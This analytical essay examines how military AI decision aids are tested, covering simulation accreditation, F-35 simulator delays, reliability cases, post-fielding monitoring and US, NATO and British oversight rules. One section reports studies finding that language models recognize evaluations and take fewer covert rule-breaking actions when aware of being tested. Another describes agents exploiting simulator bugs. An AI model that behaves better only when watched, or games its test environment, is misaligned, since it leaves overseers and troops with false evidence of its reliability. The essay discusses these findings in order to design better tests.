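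The researchers also say the trained defender stops plans 31.8 percent more often than the fixed-rule one, but the eight pairs of results they publish for the other language models' plans show a smaller difference. On average, the fixed rules stop 66.2 percent of these plans and the trained defender stops 71.5 percent, a relative rise of about 8 percent. The larger figure may come from a different set of runs. The trained defender stops more plans in most of these comparisons, but its advantage is probably smaller than 31.8 percent.

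The case for simulation over expert judgment is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers compared how a language model, human experts and the simulator ranked seven plans. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans. The language model made larger errors, such as ranking fourth a plan that the simulator ranked sixth. For these seven plans, a simulator would have corrected the language model's ranking but added almost nothing to the experts' judgment.

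IFPV's simulated war is also very simple. The map is flat, no human staff takes part, and the planner receives the position, health and ammunition of every enemy unit at the start. Nobody jams its sensors or feeds it false reports. The planning agents might do much worse with the partial information RAID received in its later games.

### Whether anyone tried to defeat the aid

An enemy in war will try to defeat the plan and may also study the software that produced it. The table shows whether an opponent in each experiment tried to defeat the decision aid itself.

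| Experiment | Who played the enemy | Attack on the aid itself |
|---|---|---|
| ICCES and CADET | Nobody, though CADET predicted enemy reactions | No |
| RAID | Human wargamers with free choice of tactics | No, they didn't know when they faced it |
| DASH-2 and DASH-3 | The published results compare tools with planners, not with an enemy | None reported |
| Crisis simulations | Scripted events or another language model | No |
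| WARBENCH | Nobody, though some reports were missing or false | No, the changes were random |
| IFPV | Software trained to predict aircraft movements | Only on the finished plans |

None of these experiments is a full test. RAID had the most inventive opponents, who hid and feinted against the commander. They did not know whether they faced software or the human staff, which made the comparison between the two fairer but also kept the opponents from learning how the software tended to behave. IFPV's defender reacts as the aircraft fly each plan, but the researchers didn't train the defender to find weaknesses in the planner or let it corrupt the planner's information.

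RAID also came closest to the four-cell design. The researchers ran games with and without the aid, first under perfect information and later under concealment. But they kept changing the software and the scenarios, so comparing the two sets of games doesn't show how much concealment alone reduced RAID's benefit.

A modern version of RAID could fill the gap cheaply. The experimenters would keep the original blind games as a baseline, then tell a second group of insurgent players that they are playing against the aid and let them study its predictions after every game. If the aid's lead over a human staff shrinks over successive games, the players are learning to exploit the aid.

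## How far a simulated result holds in war

Suppose an aid raises a staff's success rate from 50 to 65 percent in a wargame testbed. A commander who expects a similar gain in a real war is assuming that the simulated sensors, enemy and staff are close enough to the real ones, and that the aid will work as it did in the test.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction for the whole Department of Defense, defines three checks on a simulation.

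Verification means checking whether the software matches its designers' description. If the designers of the launcher game gave each missile an 80 percent chance of hitting, a tester who fires 10,000 simulated missiles should count 8,000 hits, give or take 80. A count of 7,500 would point to a bug.

Testers validate a simulation by checking how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. The program may correctly apply an 80 percent hit rate when the real missile hits only 60 percent of the time. Checking the code would not reveal this error, so testers need data from real firings.

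Accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The launcher game might be good enough to estimate how many missiles a brigade will use in a week, but useless for testing whether an aid can detect camouflaged launchers, because it gives the aid a ready-made label instead of an image. The instruction requires a statement of intended use to cover the problem, how testers will run the simulation and what kind of output they will take from it. For the launcher game, the statement might read "to compare mission success with and without the aid, using human staffs, against truck-mounted launchers in forest under radio jamming", and accreditation for that purpose would not cover a naval battle.

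### What Manual 5000.102 requires

Stricter rules apply when a simulation supplies official test results in place of live data. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) took effect on the same day as the department's manual on testing AI. It makes the agency that runs the operational test responsible for accrediting the simulation. Accreditation must come before the official runs unless the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, grants a waiver.

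The agency has to write its acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. For the launcher game, it might require simulated detection rates to fall within ten percentage points of real drones' rates, both in forest and in towns. Testers who set the limit after seeing the results could be tempted to accept whatever gap they found.

Engineers then repeat a cycle of prediction, live test and refinement. The simulation predicts how often a drone will spot a launcher under a net, a crew flies the drone over a real truck under a net, and engineers correct the simulation. The live flights have to match the simulated conditions and cover as much of the intended range of use as possible. Engineers may not validate the simulation with data they used to build, fit or train it, so after each correction they need data from flights they have not used. The independent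 test set serves the same purpose in testing an AI model.

The manual tells testers to collect live data so they extrapolate as little as possible. Where they have no live data, they can vary the model's assumptions to see which ones matter, compare it with a more detailed model, ask experts, or validate its parts and the connections between them separately. They can also extrapolate from well-established physical laws if they understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. The manual says missing data may sometimes rule out accreditation for the conditions in question.

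Testers must also report two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation and shrinks as they collect more samples. Systematic uncertainty comes from an unknown constant error, which more samples don't reduce. Jeremy Werner, then chief scientist at DOT&E, points out in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* (2023) that statistical uncertainty can become systematic. If a real missile hits in 16 of 20 live shots, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. If an engineer enters 80 percent into the simulator and runs a million games, the result will be very precise but may be wrong, because the true hit rate may not be 80 percent. Testers should repeat the games with hit rates across the whole range and report how much the results change.

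### The premises behind the inference

The step from simulated success to reliability in the field rests on four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence testers can collect | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensors, weapons and jammers behave like real ones | Flights, firings and jamming on a test range | Terrain, weather and enemy equipment that the range lacks |
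| The enemy acts like the simulated opponent | Past wars, intelligence, games against human opponents | What this enemy will do after seeing the aid at work |
| Officers use the aid as they did in the game | Trials with inserted errors, live exercises | Behavior under fear, fatigue and real responsibility |
| The aid works as it did in the test | Version records, trials with real data feeds | The effect of updates and unfamiliar inputs |

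A tester might put the chances that these premises hold at 95, 60, 80 and 90 percent. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 41 percent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 25 to 60 percent. If a premise fails, the simulated result might still turn out right, but the test is no longer the reason to expect it.

The invented figures also show where more work would help. Raising the first figure to 99 percent with a better physics model would bring the total only to 43 percent, while raising the second from 60 to 80 percent would bring it to 55 percent. Testers may still prefer to work on the physics model because they know how to improve it.

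### Why physics is easier to check than the enemy

Radio signals obey the same laws in peace and war. An engineer who measures a signal at 10 kilometers in open air can calculate that it will be about a quarter as strong at 20 kilometers. Hills and trees complicate the calculation, but the engineer can measure their effects too.

Werner relies on this regularity to argue that a few live tests, combined with established physical laws, can support credible conclusions about untested conditions. NASA measures small aircraft models in a wind tunnel and uses a computer model of airflow to scale the results up to full-size aircraft. Engineers use the tunnel data to calibrate and check the computer model, and can later compare its predictions with the finished aircraft. The US nuclear weapons program stopped underground explosions in the 1990s and has since relied on simulations, which it checks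 against current experiments and records of the old explosions.

No comparable law governs an enemy commander's choices. If the opposing team hid its launchers in barns in ten exercises, testers still know little about where a different army will hide them next year. That army can also change its methods after studying the aid's first strikes. Testers can have soldiers act out an enemy's known doctrine on a range to check whether the aid copes with it, but this does not show whether the enemy will follow that doctrine.

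The Department of Defense makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority for validating how simulations represent foreign forces. The agency's analysts can check the range of a simulated missile against intelligence on the real one, but they have much less evidence for checking a simulated general's decisions.

Even models of enemy equipment are scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated for operational testing. DOT&E also wants test ranges to have movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. Testers of the launcher aid could use these to check whether a trick that worked in the simulator also works on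 a real camera.

The best available way to account for the enemy's choices is to test the aid against several plausible opponents and report each result separately. Suppose the aid improves the staff's performance by 15 points against a scripted enemy and by 8 points against human players, but worsens it by 5 points against an opponent who has studied the aid. The average, a gain of 6 points, would not describe the result against any of the three.

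The premise about users falls somewhere in between. Testers can watch real officers handle wrong advice, and an exercise with a tired staff and broken radios is closer to war than one in a quiet classroom. But everyone in an exercise knows that a wrong decision won't kill anyone. Officers might check advice more carefully when lives depend on it, or less carefully when missiles are landing nearby, so an exercise could understate or overstate how carefully they would check it in war.

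### When the aid fits the simulator instead of the war

An aid that searches for winning plans will also find the simulator's mistakes. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers trained software players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let players move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The first Go attacker similarly won by exploiting the scoring rules for computer play. Neither system is a military aid, but military simulators also contain errors, and a planner that searches them for victories is likewise rewarded for exploiting those errors.

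Searching more plans makes the problem worse, even if the simulator has no major bug. Suppose 300 plans would each succeed half the time in war, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error, typically about 5 percentage points. The plan that looks best will appear to succeed about 64 percent of the time, although it is no better than the rest. The Air Force's DASH-2 tools produced about 300 solutions per problem. Testers can reduce this overestimate by scoring the top plan again in a simulator with different errors, then trying its key step on a test range.

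Testing an aid in the simulator it was trained in can give misleading results, even if the aid never does anything physically impossible. If the simulated enemy always waits three minutes before moving a launcher, an aid may learn to rely on that delay, and a test in the same simulator would reward it for doing so. Huang and colleagues trained the defender in their IFPV experiments on records from the same simulator they used to score it, so its success shows how well it predicts aircraft in that simulator. A second simulator would be a better test, unless the builders of both took the three-minute delay from the same intelligence report.

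A similar problem arises when one language model serves as adviser, opponent and judge. Suppose the model predicts that an enemy who loses his drones will withdraw. As adviser it recommends attacking the drones, as opponent it withdraws, and as judge it rates the withdrawal as realistic. All three answers depend on the same prediction, so their agreement is weak evidence that a real enemy would withdraw.

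The direct evidence covers pairs of roles. In WARBENCH, three of the tested models also served as judges and may have favored answers like their own. Using a different company's model for each role may not help much. When Epstein replaced one AI judge with another, few rulings changed beyond what the judges' own inconsistency would explain. This could mean that both judged well or that they shared assumptions. Using human players and umpires in a sample of the games would help tell these explanations apart.

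### Models that recognize a test

A language model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A wargame contains many clues, such as invented country names, round coordinates, reports without spelling mistakes and a battle that starts at exactly 0600.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline and 50 percent for guessing. Recognizing a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it sometimes does. Models took fewer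 covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated.

Neither study tested a military aid, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, a small change in behavior could badly distort a test for rare errors. Suppose an aid never recommends a forbidden strike in cases it recognizes as tests, but recommends one in 2 percent of all other cases. If it recognizes 90 percent of the test cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the rate in the field.

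Testers can check whether an aid behaves differently when it detects a simulation by removing the clues from some cases, adding more to others and comparing the results. They can also avoid most artificial clues by running the aid on live data from a headquarters without showing its advice to the staff. Telling the model that a scenario is real provides little evidence, because the model may not treat the statement as true. An image recognizer has no comparable understanding of its situation, but it can still respond to visual quirks in synthetic images that real ones lack.

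### The F-35's simulator

The F-35 fighter jet's Joint Simulation Environment is a well-documented example of the work it takes to get a complex combat simulation into operational testing, though the jet is not a decision aid. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits at a naval air station in Maryland. The simulator runs the aircraft's own mission software alongside models of other weapons and enemy defenses. An official says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* that the program needed the simulator because the threats on open-air test ranges were too few and too simple to test the aircraft fully. An earlier simulator, VSim, had the same purpose, according to POGO's *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*.

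The test plan required 64 simulated missions against modern threats, due to be finished in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*. DOT&E reported that all 64 were still outstanding at the end of that month. GAO's earlier *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reports that the program office had concluded in August that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities.

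GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reports that the simulator had 32 faults in April 2022 that the program had to fix before testing, and that six remained in February 2023. In one example, a display lost track of certain surface-to-air missiles under some conditions. A pilot shot down in such a simulation might have lost because of the display fault rather than the missile's capability.

The program's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on September 1, 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that 65 deficiencies against the full requirements remained. GAO's count of six covered only essential repairs, so the difference doesn't show an increase. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the test would be adequate. Crews then flew 11 missions defending against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft,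 ground targets and air defenses. They finished on September 21, according to the Air Force's operational test center, AFOTEC.

The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, 12 years after the original date given by GAO, March 2012. Navy Times' *DoD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023) starts from a later target of December 2019 and attributes the repeated delays after 2019 to the simulator. It is therefore fairer to attribute roughly four of the 12 years to the simulator.

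The financial cost is harder to isolate. GAO reports a $13.4 billion rise in procurement costs but attributes it partly to stretching deliveries over more years, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of the simulator's delay. Meanwhile, the program was already building more than 125 aircraft a year, and GAO warned that fixing faults in finished aircraft costs more than fixing them before production. In 2021 the program's head said it was "effectively at full-rate production", according to Defense Daily.

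The need for human pilots also limited the number of runs. Even if all 11 missions against aircraft had succeeded, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 24 percent in such missions. The simulator provided realistic tests of situations that the ranges couldn't create, but 64 missions are too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand missions.

Validation also has to be repeated when the aircraft changes. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* says that engineers began adding a model of newer aircraft software to the simulator in August 2024 and planned to accredit it for operational testing in fiscal year 2027, more than two years later. Maven's staff, by contrast, retrained models overnight in Ukraine. If a testbed for such an aid needed two years of validation after each change, its results would describe a version no longer in use. A testbed therefore needs to keep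 the aid separate from the simulated world, so that testers can replace the aid without revalidating everything else.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Many wargamers think games can reveal failures but can't measure how often they will happen. Testers need only one convincing case to show that an aid can mistake a dummy for a launcher. If the simulator produces one, they can put a real dummy on a range and see whether the aid makes the same mistake. But to estimate how often this will happen in war, they would need a representative sample of future battles, which nobody has. A game's scenarios can't serve as that sample because its designers chose them, often for being difficult or interesting.

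Werner's case for calibrated simulation is strongest where live tests are impossible and the physics is well understood. Refusing to calculate anything is also risky, because commanders will still decide whether to use an aid and may rely on a developer's demonstration instead. A simulation with a stated margin of error can at least show which assumptions the decision depends on.

The two positions conflict less if testers separate how often the aid fails in a given situation from how often the situation occurs. Suppose a well-calibrated simulation shows that the aid gives bad advice in 2 percent of cases without decoys and 30 percent of cases with them. If the enemy uses decoys in a share d of cases, the overall failure rate is:

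failure rate = 2% × (1 − d) + 30% × d

The overall error rate is 4.8 percent if decoys appear in 10 percent of cases and 24.4 percent if they appear in 80 percent. Range tests can support the error rates used in this calculation, 2 percent without decoys and 30 percent with them, but they cannot establish d, the share of cases with decoys. An enemy who learns of the weakness can raise that share to 100 percent.

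The calculation is useful even without a forecast of d. If a staff without the aid makes bad decisions in 10 percent of cases, with or without decoys, and would follow the aid's advice every time, the aid reduces errors only while the enemy uses decoys in fewer than about 29 percent of cases. A single failure rate from a wargame would not show this threshold. A commander can compare the threshold with current intelligence and stop using the aid if decoy use rises above it.

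Calibrated simulation therefore deserves more weight for questions about sensors, weapons and timing than for overall predictions of success. Werner acknowledges that the models may prove wrong in combat "despite our best efforts", and wants testers ready to correct them quickly with data from real operations. To do that, testers need records of what the aid recommended, what the staff did and what was actually there.

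## How test evidence governs fielding and oversight

A test report on the launcher aid might contain a good score for ordinary use, a bad one under attack and a list of faults the developer hasn't fixed. Someone still has to decide who may use the aid, where, and for which decisions. British defense engineers answer a similar question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A reliability case makes the same kind of argument about how well an aid performs.

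### From scores to an argument

The case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "When a brigade uses the aid in forest or desert, no more than 2 percent of the launcher positions it recommends will be wrong." The writer divides this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Results from the independent test set might support the claim that the aid locates launchers accurately, and version records might support the claim that the brigade will receive the software the testers examined. If evidence comes from a simulation, the writer must also attach the simulation's accreditation.

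The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI describes something close to this without using the term. Testers must define the "operational space", collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across that whole space. Gaps are easier to find in an argument than in a set of scores, because a claim without evidence stands out. But a developer who writes the case can still select favorable evidence, so the agency that decides on release should ask someone else to write the strongest case against the aid from the same records.

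Test evidence also sets the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the evidence supports using the aid. The limits depend on combinations of conditions, so if the aid passed in snow by day and in rain at night, but nobody tested it in snow at night, snow at night is outside the envelope.

### A restricted release

Suppose the commander accepts the 2 percent limit and counts a position as wrong if it is more than 50 meters from any launcher. In 600 independent trials under normal conditions, the aid recommends five wrong positions, or 0.8 percent. Testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1.7 percent, so the aid passes.

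The red team then broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, which make the drone miscalculate its own location. The aid still recognizes launchers in the video, but it calculates their positions from the drone's, so it places some of them hundreds of meters from where they are. In 100 trials, 38 positions are wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be from 29 to 48 percent.

The developer adds a check that compares the drone's position from satellite navigation with one calculated by matching the ground below to a map. If the two differ by more than 50 meters, the aid withholds the launcher's position. In 300 fresh trials with false signals, the check withholds 270 positions and lets 30 reach the screen, 12 of which are wrong.

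The developer could truthfully report that the aid now shows a wrong position in only 4 percent of attacked trials (12 out of 300), down from 38 percent. But the aid showed a position in only 30 of those trials, so a position that an officer sees during such an attack has a 40 percent chance of being wrong (12 out of 30). The aid therefore still fails to meet the commander's limit wherever the enemy sends false signals.

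The check is more useful where attacks are occasional. Suppose false signals affect a share s of cases, and the check never withholds a position in normal conditions. The share of displayed positions that are wrong is then:

error rate = [0.0083(1 − s) + 0.04s] / (1 − 0.9s)

This stays below 2 percent if s is below about 23 percent. Without the check, s would have to stay below about 3 percent. Both limits ignore sampling error, and an enemy can raise s by attacking more often. The testers therefore recommend a release that excludes known attacks and uses the check as a backup.

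| Part of the decision | Terms in this example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Suggest possible launchers for an analyst to confirm |
| Operating envelope | Forest and desert, in the combinations of weather and light that testers sampled |
| Exclusion | Areas with a report of false navigation signals in the past 48 hours |
| Automatic limit | No launcher position on the screen when the drone's two positions disagree |
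| User's duty | Before a strike, confirm the position from a source that doesn't use satellite navigation |
| Version | The tested model, check and map database, with no automatic updates |
| Expiry | Six months, unless new evidence supports an extension |

These terms let the brigade use the aid while the developer works on the fault. They protect people only if the staff can follow them, and a brigade can't avoid false signals unless someone detects them and passes on a warning. Testers should therefore run an exercise in which the signals start without notice, and measure how long officers keep using the positions. The enemy could also adapt by shifting the drone's apparent position by 45 meters, which wouldn't trigger the check but could push a slightly inaccurate launcher position past the 50-meter limit.

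### Monitoring, earlier versions and retests

The manual requires a program's test strategy to include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. The program manager must also set the criteria that trigger operational tests after fielding. Testers must help detect data drift, a change in the inputs over time. They must also support automatic alerts or shutdowns and a return to "prior versions or safer modes" if performance becomes a problem. The manual gives no thresholds for these measures, so each program has to choose its own.

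Suppose analysts check 50 randomly chosen recommendations a week against independent sources, and an alarm sounds if they find three or more errors. If the aid's true error rate is 1 percent, they will get a false alarm about once every 72 weeks. If the rate jumps to 10 percent, the alarm has an 89 percent chance of sounding in the first week. If it rises to 4 percent, twice the commander's limit, the chance is only 32 percent each week. A larger sample would catch the smaller change sooner but take more of the analysts' time. Analysts should also search some raw video without the aid, because checking its recommendations can't reveal launchers it missed.

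The staff can monitor the inputs without knowing the right answers. If the drone's two positions start to disagree more often, the staff can suspect false signals before anyone has confirmed a wrong recommendation. But a change in the inputs doesn't show whether errors have increased, so the staff needs to monitor errors too.

Returning to an earlier version works well when an update caused the fault. It wouldn't help against false navigation signals, because the earlier version relied on satellite navigation too. A safer mode would keep the labels and hide every launcher position. Technicians also need to practice returning to an earlier version, since it may no longer work with the current data feeds.

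The manual lists new sensors, data and data feeds, and a changing threat, as reasons to re-evaluate a system. A program manager could add a new region, a monitoring alarm or a near miss to that list. Repeating every test after every change would rule out quick repairs, so the amount of retesting should depend on the change. A new camera calls for new image trials, while a new language model also calls for new trials with users, because officers may trust its more fluent summaries too much.

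### Who can demand evidence

A commander can refuse to use an aid but often sees only a summary of its tests, so the most useful thing to request is the conditions in which it failed. The manual tells test agencies to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to training data and a model's internal numbers. If the contract leaves those terms out, the agencies may have to test a vendor's model using only its inputs and outputs.

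A vendor that sells access to a closed language model can change the model after the test. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 5 known as NSPM-11, orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule seems aimed mainly at vendors who might cut off access, but it also protects test evidence, because an unannounced update would leave troops with an untested aid. The rule doesn't require vendors to share training data.

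NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing. Replacing a vendor creates more work for testers, because an aid needs a separate set of results for each model it can run on. Kane and Chaudhry write that on May 1, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

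Military lawyers can ask for evidence when they review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires member states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a member, and the United States isn't but reviews weapons under its own policy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory reviews of decision aids too. A lawyer reviewing the launcher aid would need to know how often it puts a launcher on top of a house, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

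Legislators can demand reports and penalize delay. According to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. But getting evidence from vendors may become harder. Defense Daily's *Officials* reports that President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests.

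### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers decision aids

The Pentagon last updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (March 2026). NSPM-11 ordered a new update within 90 days, by September 3. No updated text appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version remains the one to examine.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". The weapons must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

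The gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe exists because the directive applies to "weapon systems", and a platform that ranks targets at a headquarters fires nothing itself. But the boundary is less clear than their memo suggests, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets for an operator to select from. A ranking program built into a missile battery could therefore fall under the directive, while the same program running on a headquarters laptop might not.

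CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the definitions rather than rewriting them entirely. But with broader coverage, a review designed for missiles could delay a harmless tool that sorts reports. A rule based on what a recommendation can lead to would distinguish such tools from targeting software better than one based on whether the software is part of a weapon.

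A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, but assigning responsibility to operators doesn't give them any test results. The official also said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". That overstates what the directive requires, since it permits weapons to select and attack targets without further human action once they have been through the required reviews.

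Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that a named person be accountable for each engagement and that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, three ten-minute reviews of each target would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. That is manageable for a large headquarters, provided the reviewers check independent sources instead of rereading the aid's output.

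### Fewer overseers and faster deployment

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The military services run tests through their own agencies, so the order didn't end operational testing. But DOT&E approves test plans for major programs and reports independently on the results, and with half the staff it can examine fewer plans closely. No public figures show how the cuts have affected tests of decision aids.

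The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 then set a much faster schedule. Kane and Chaudhry report that it calls for adopting frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. The board could therefore waive a test required only by a Pentagon manual, but not one required by statute. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, which include Ender's Foundry.

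Thirty days is enough for some kinds of testing. Running 3,000 ten-minute trials one after another would take about 21 days, and computers can run many at once. Recruiting officers for trials with inserted errors, letting a red team adapt, and retesting repairs would be much harder to fit in.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to put "rigorous" testing measures in place. It defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, a demanding standard that few public tests of decision aids address. Its public text gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes, but does not contain the one-month deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it.

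They also criticize NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for assurance, which is mostly fair. The memorandum does require the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by October 3. But it assigns nobody to test each aid before release, and it leaves open whether the methods will be public. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

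### What Congress has required

Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1533 sets up a Pentagon team to assess and oversee AI models. LawAI says the act requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. The framework could cover the language models that the testing manual leaves out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress to fund more testing in the meantime because aids are already in use and the framework is unfinished.

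A framework for models would still leave out much of a decision aid. The launcher aid failed because of the drone's navigation, and would have failed in the same way with a flawless model. The team would need to assess each model together with its sensors, databases and users.

Section 1061 of the same act concerns notifying Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* explains that the section adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. A decision aid outside the directive needs no waiver, so Congress wouldn't learn about it through these notifications.

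The fiscal 2027 act isn't law yet. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, and a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. MeriTalk reports that the House bill would create a program to track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Such a program could connect a fault in one headquarters with the same fault in another, which a single unit's monitoring can't do.

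An earlier House Armed Services Committee draft of the act included sections titled "AI Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and "Update of Policy on Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems". The second title is broad enough to include decision aids. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on the final text.

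### British, NATO and Red Cross positions

The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, apply to AI throughout British defense, including decision aids that don't count as weapons. The rules also make named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in their organizations.

NATO's 2021 principles require AI applications to have explicit, well-defined uses and call for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Defining uses this way is close to setting an operating envelope. NATO leaves much of the certification to its members, so two allies could approve the same aid on different evidence.

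The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that AI should support human judgment in decisions to use force without replacing it. It warns that machine speed can leave people too little time to make the judgments the law requires. An aid that passes every accuracy test could still fail this standard if officers have only ten seconds to review each target.

None of the three specifies a maximum error rate. That is reasonable for general rules, since a limit suited to sorting supply requests would be far too loose for targeting. But someone still has to set a limit for each aid.

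### Whether to test before fielding

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay leads to deaths. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo telling commanders to weigh both the risk of waiting and the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. The interim approvals resemble the launcher aid's restricted release, although the memo doesn't cover decision aids.

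Supporters of independent testing reply that a faulty aid causes deaths too. Suppose testing takes a month, a good aid would save two lives in that time, and a seriously faulty one would cause ten deaths before its users noticed. If the test always finds the fault, waiting is better when the chance of such a fault is above about 17 percent. If the test finds it only half the time, the threshold rises to about 29 percent. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the test is faster and finds more faults.

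Use in the field also reveals faults that no tester thought of, as Maven's staff found when they tried the system on Russian tanks. But users learn from failures only if they record them, and the US military said it couldn't tell which Iran strikes had used AI. Advocates of speed can answer that better records would solve this, and their opponents would want those records too. They would still disagree about who should bear the risks of learning this way, because the people near a wrongly chosen target never agreed to take part in a trial.

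Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation can also slow adoption, because operators stop trusting a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then work around it. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people followed random advice. Operators might trust an untested aid too much until its first public failure and too little afterward.

The counter-drone memo also directs officials to reuse test results when another service has already cleared the same system or use, which avoids repeating tests needlessly. For a decision aid, the region, data feeds and enemy would also have to be the same. The memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If approvals need no equivalent explanation, officials will find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to refuse one.

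The case for independent testing before release is strongest when a wrong recommendation could kill someone before the staff notices the error. An aid that drafts supply schedules can enter use sooner, because people can usually correct a bad schedule.

### Checking secret results

The Pentagon has good reason to keep a detailed list of an aid's failures secret, because the list would help an enemy, but it has sometimes withheld much more. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the directive's review process.

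The Pentagon could publish much of a reliability case without showing an enemy how to beat the aid. It could state who ran the test, how many independent trials they ran, how many versions failed before one passed, whether a red team could adapt its attacks, and when the approval expires. It could also publish the number of waivers and retests each year. Readers could then see whether anyone independent had tested the aid, though they couldn't confirm that it works.

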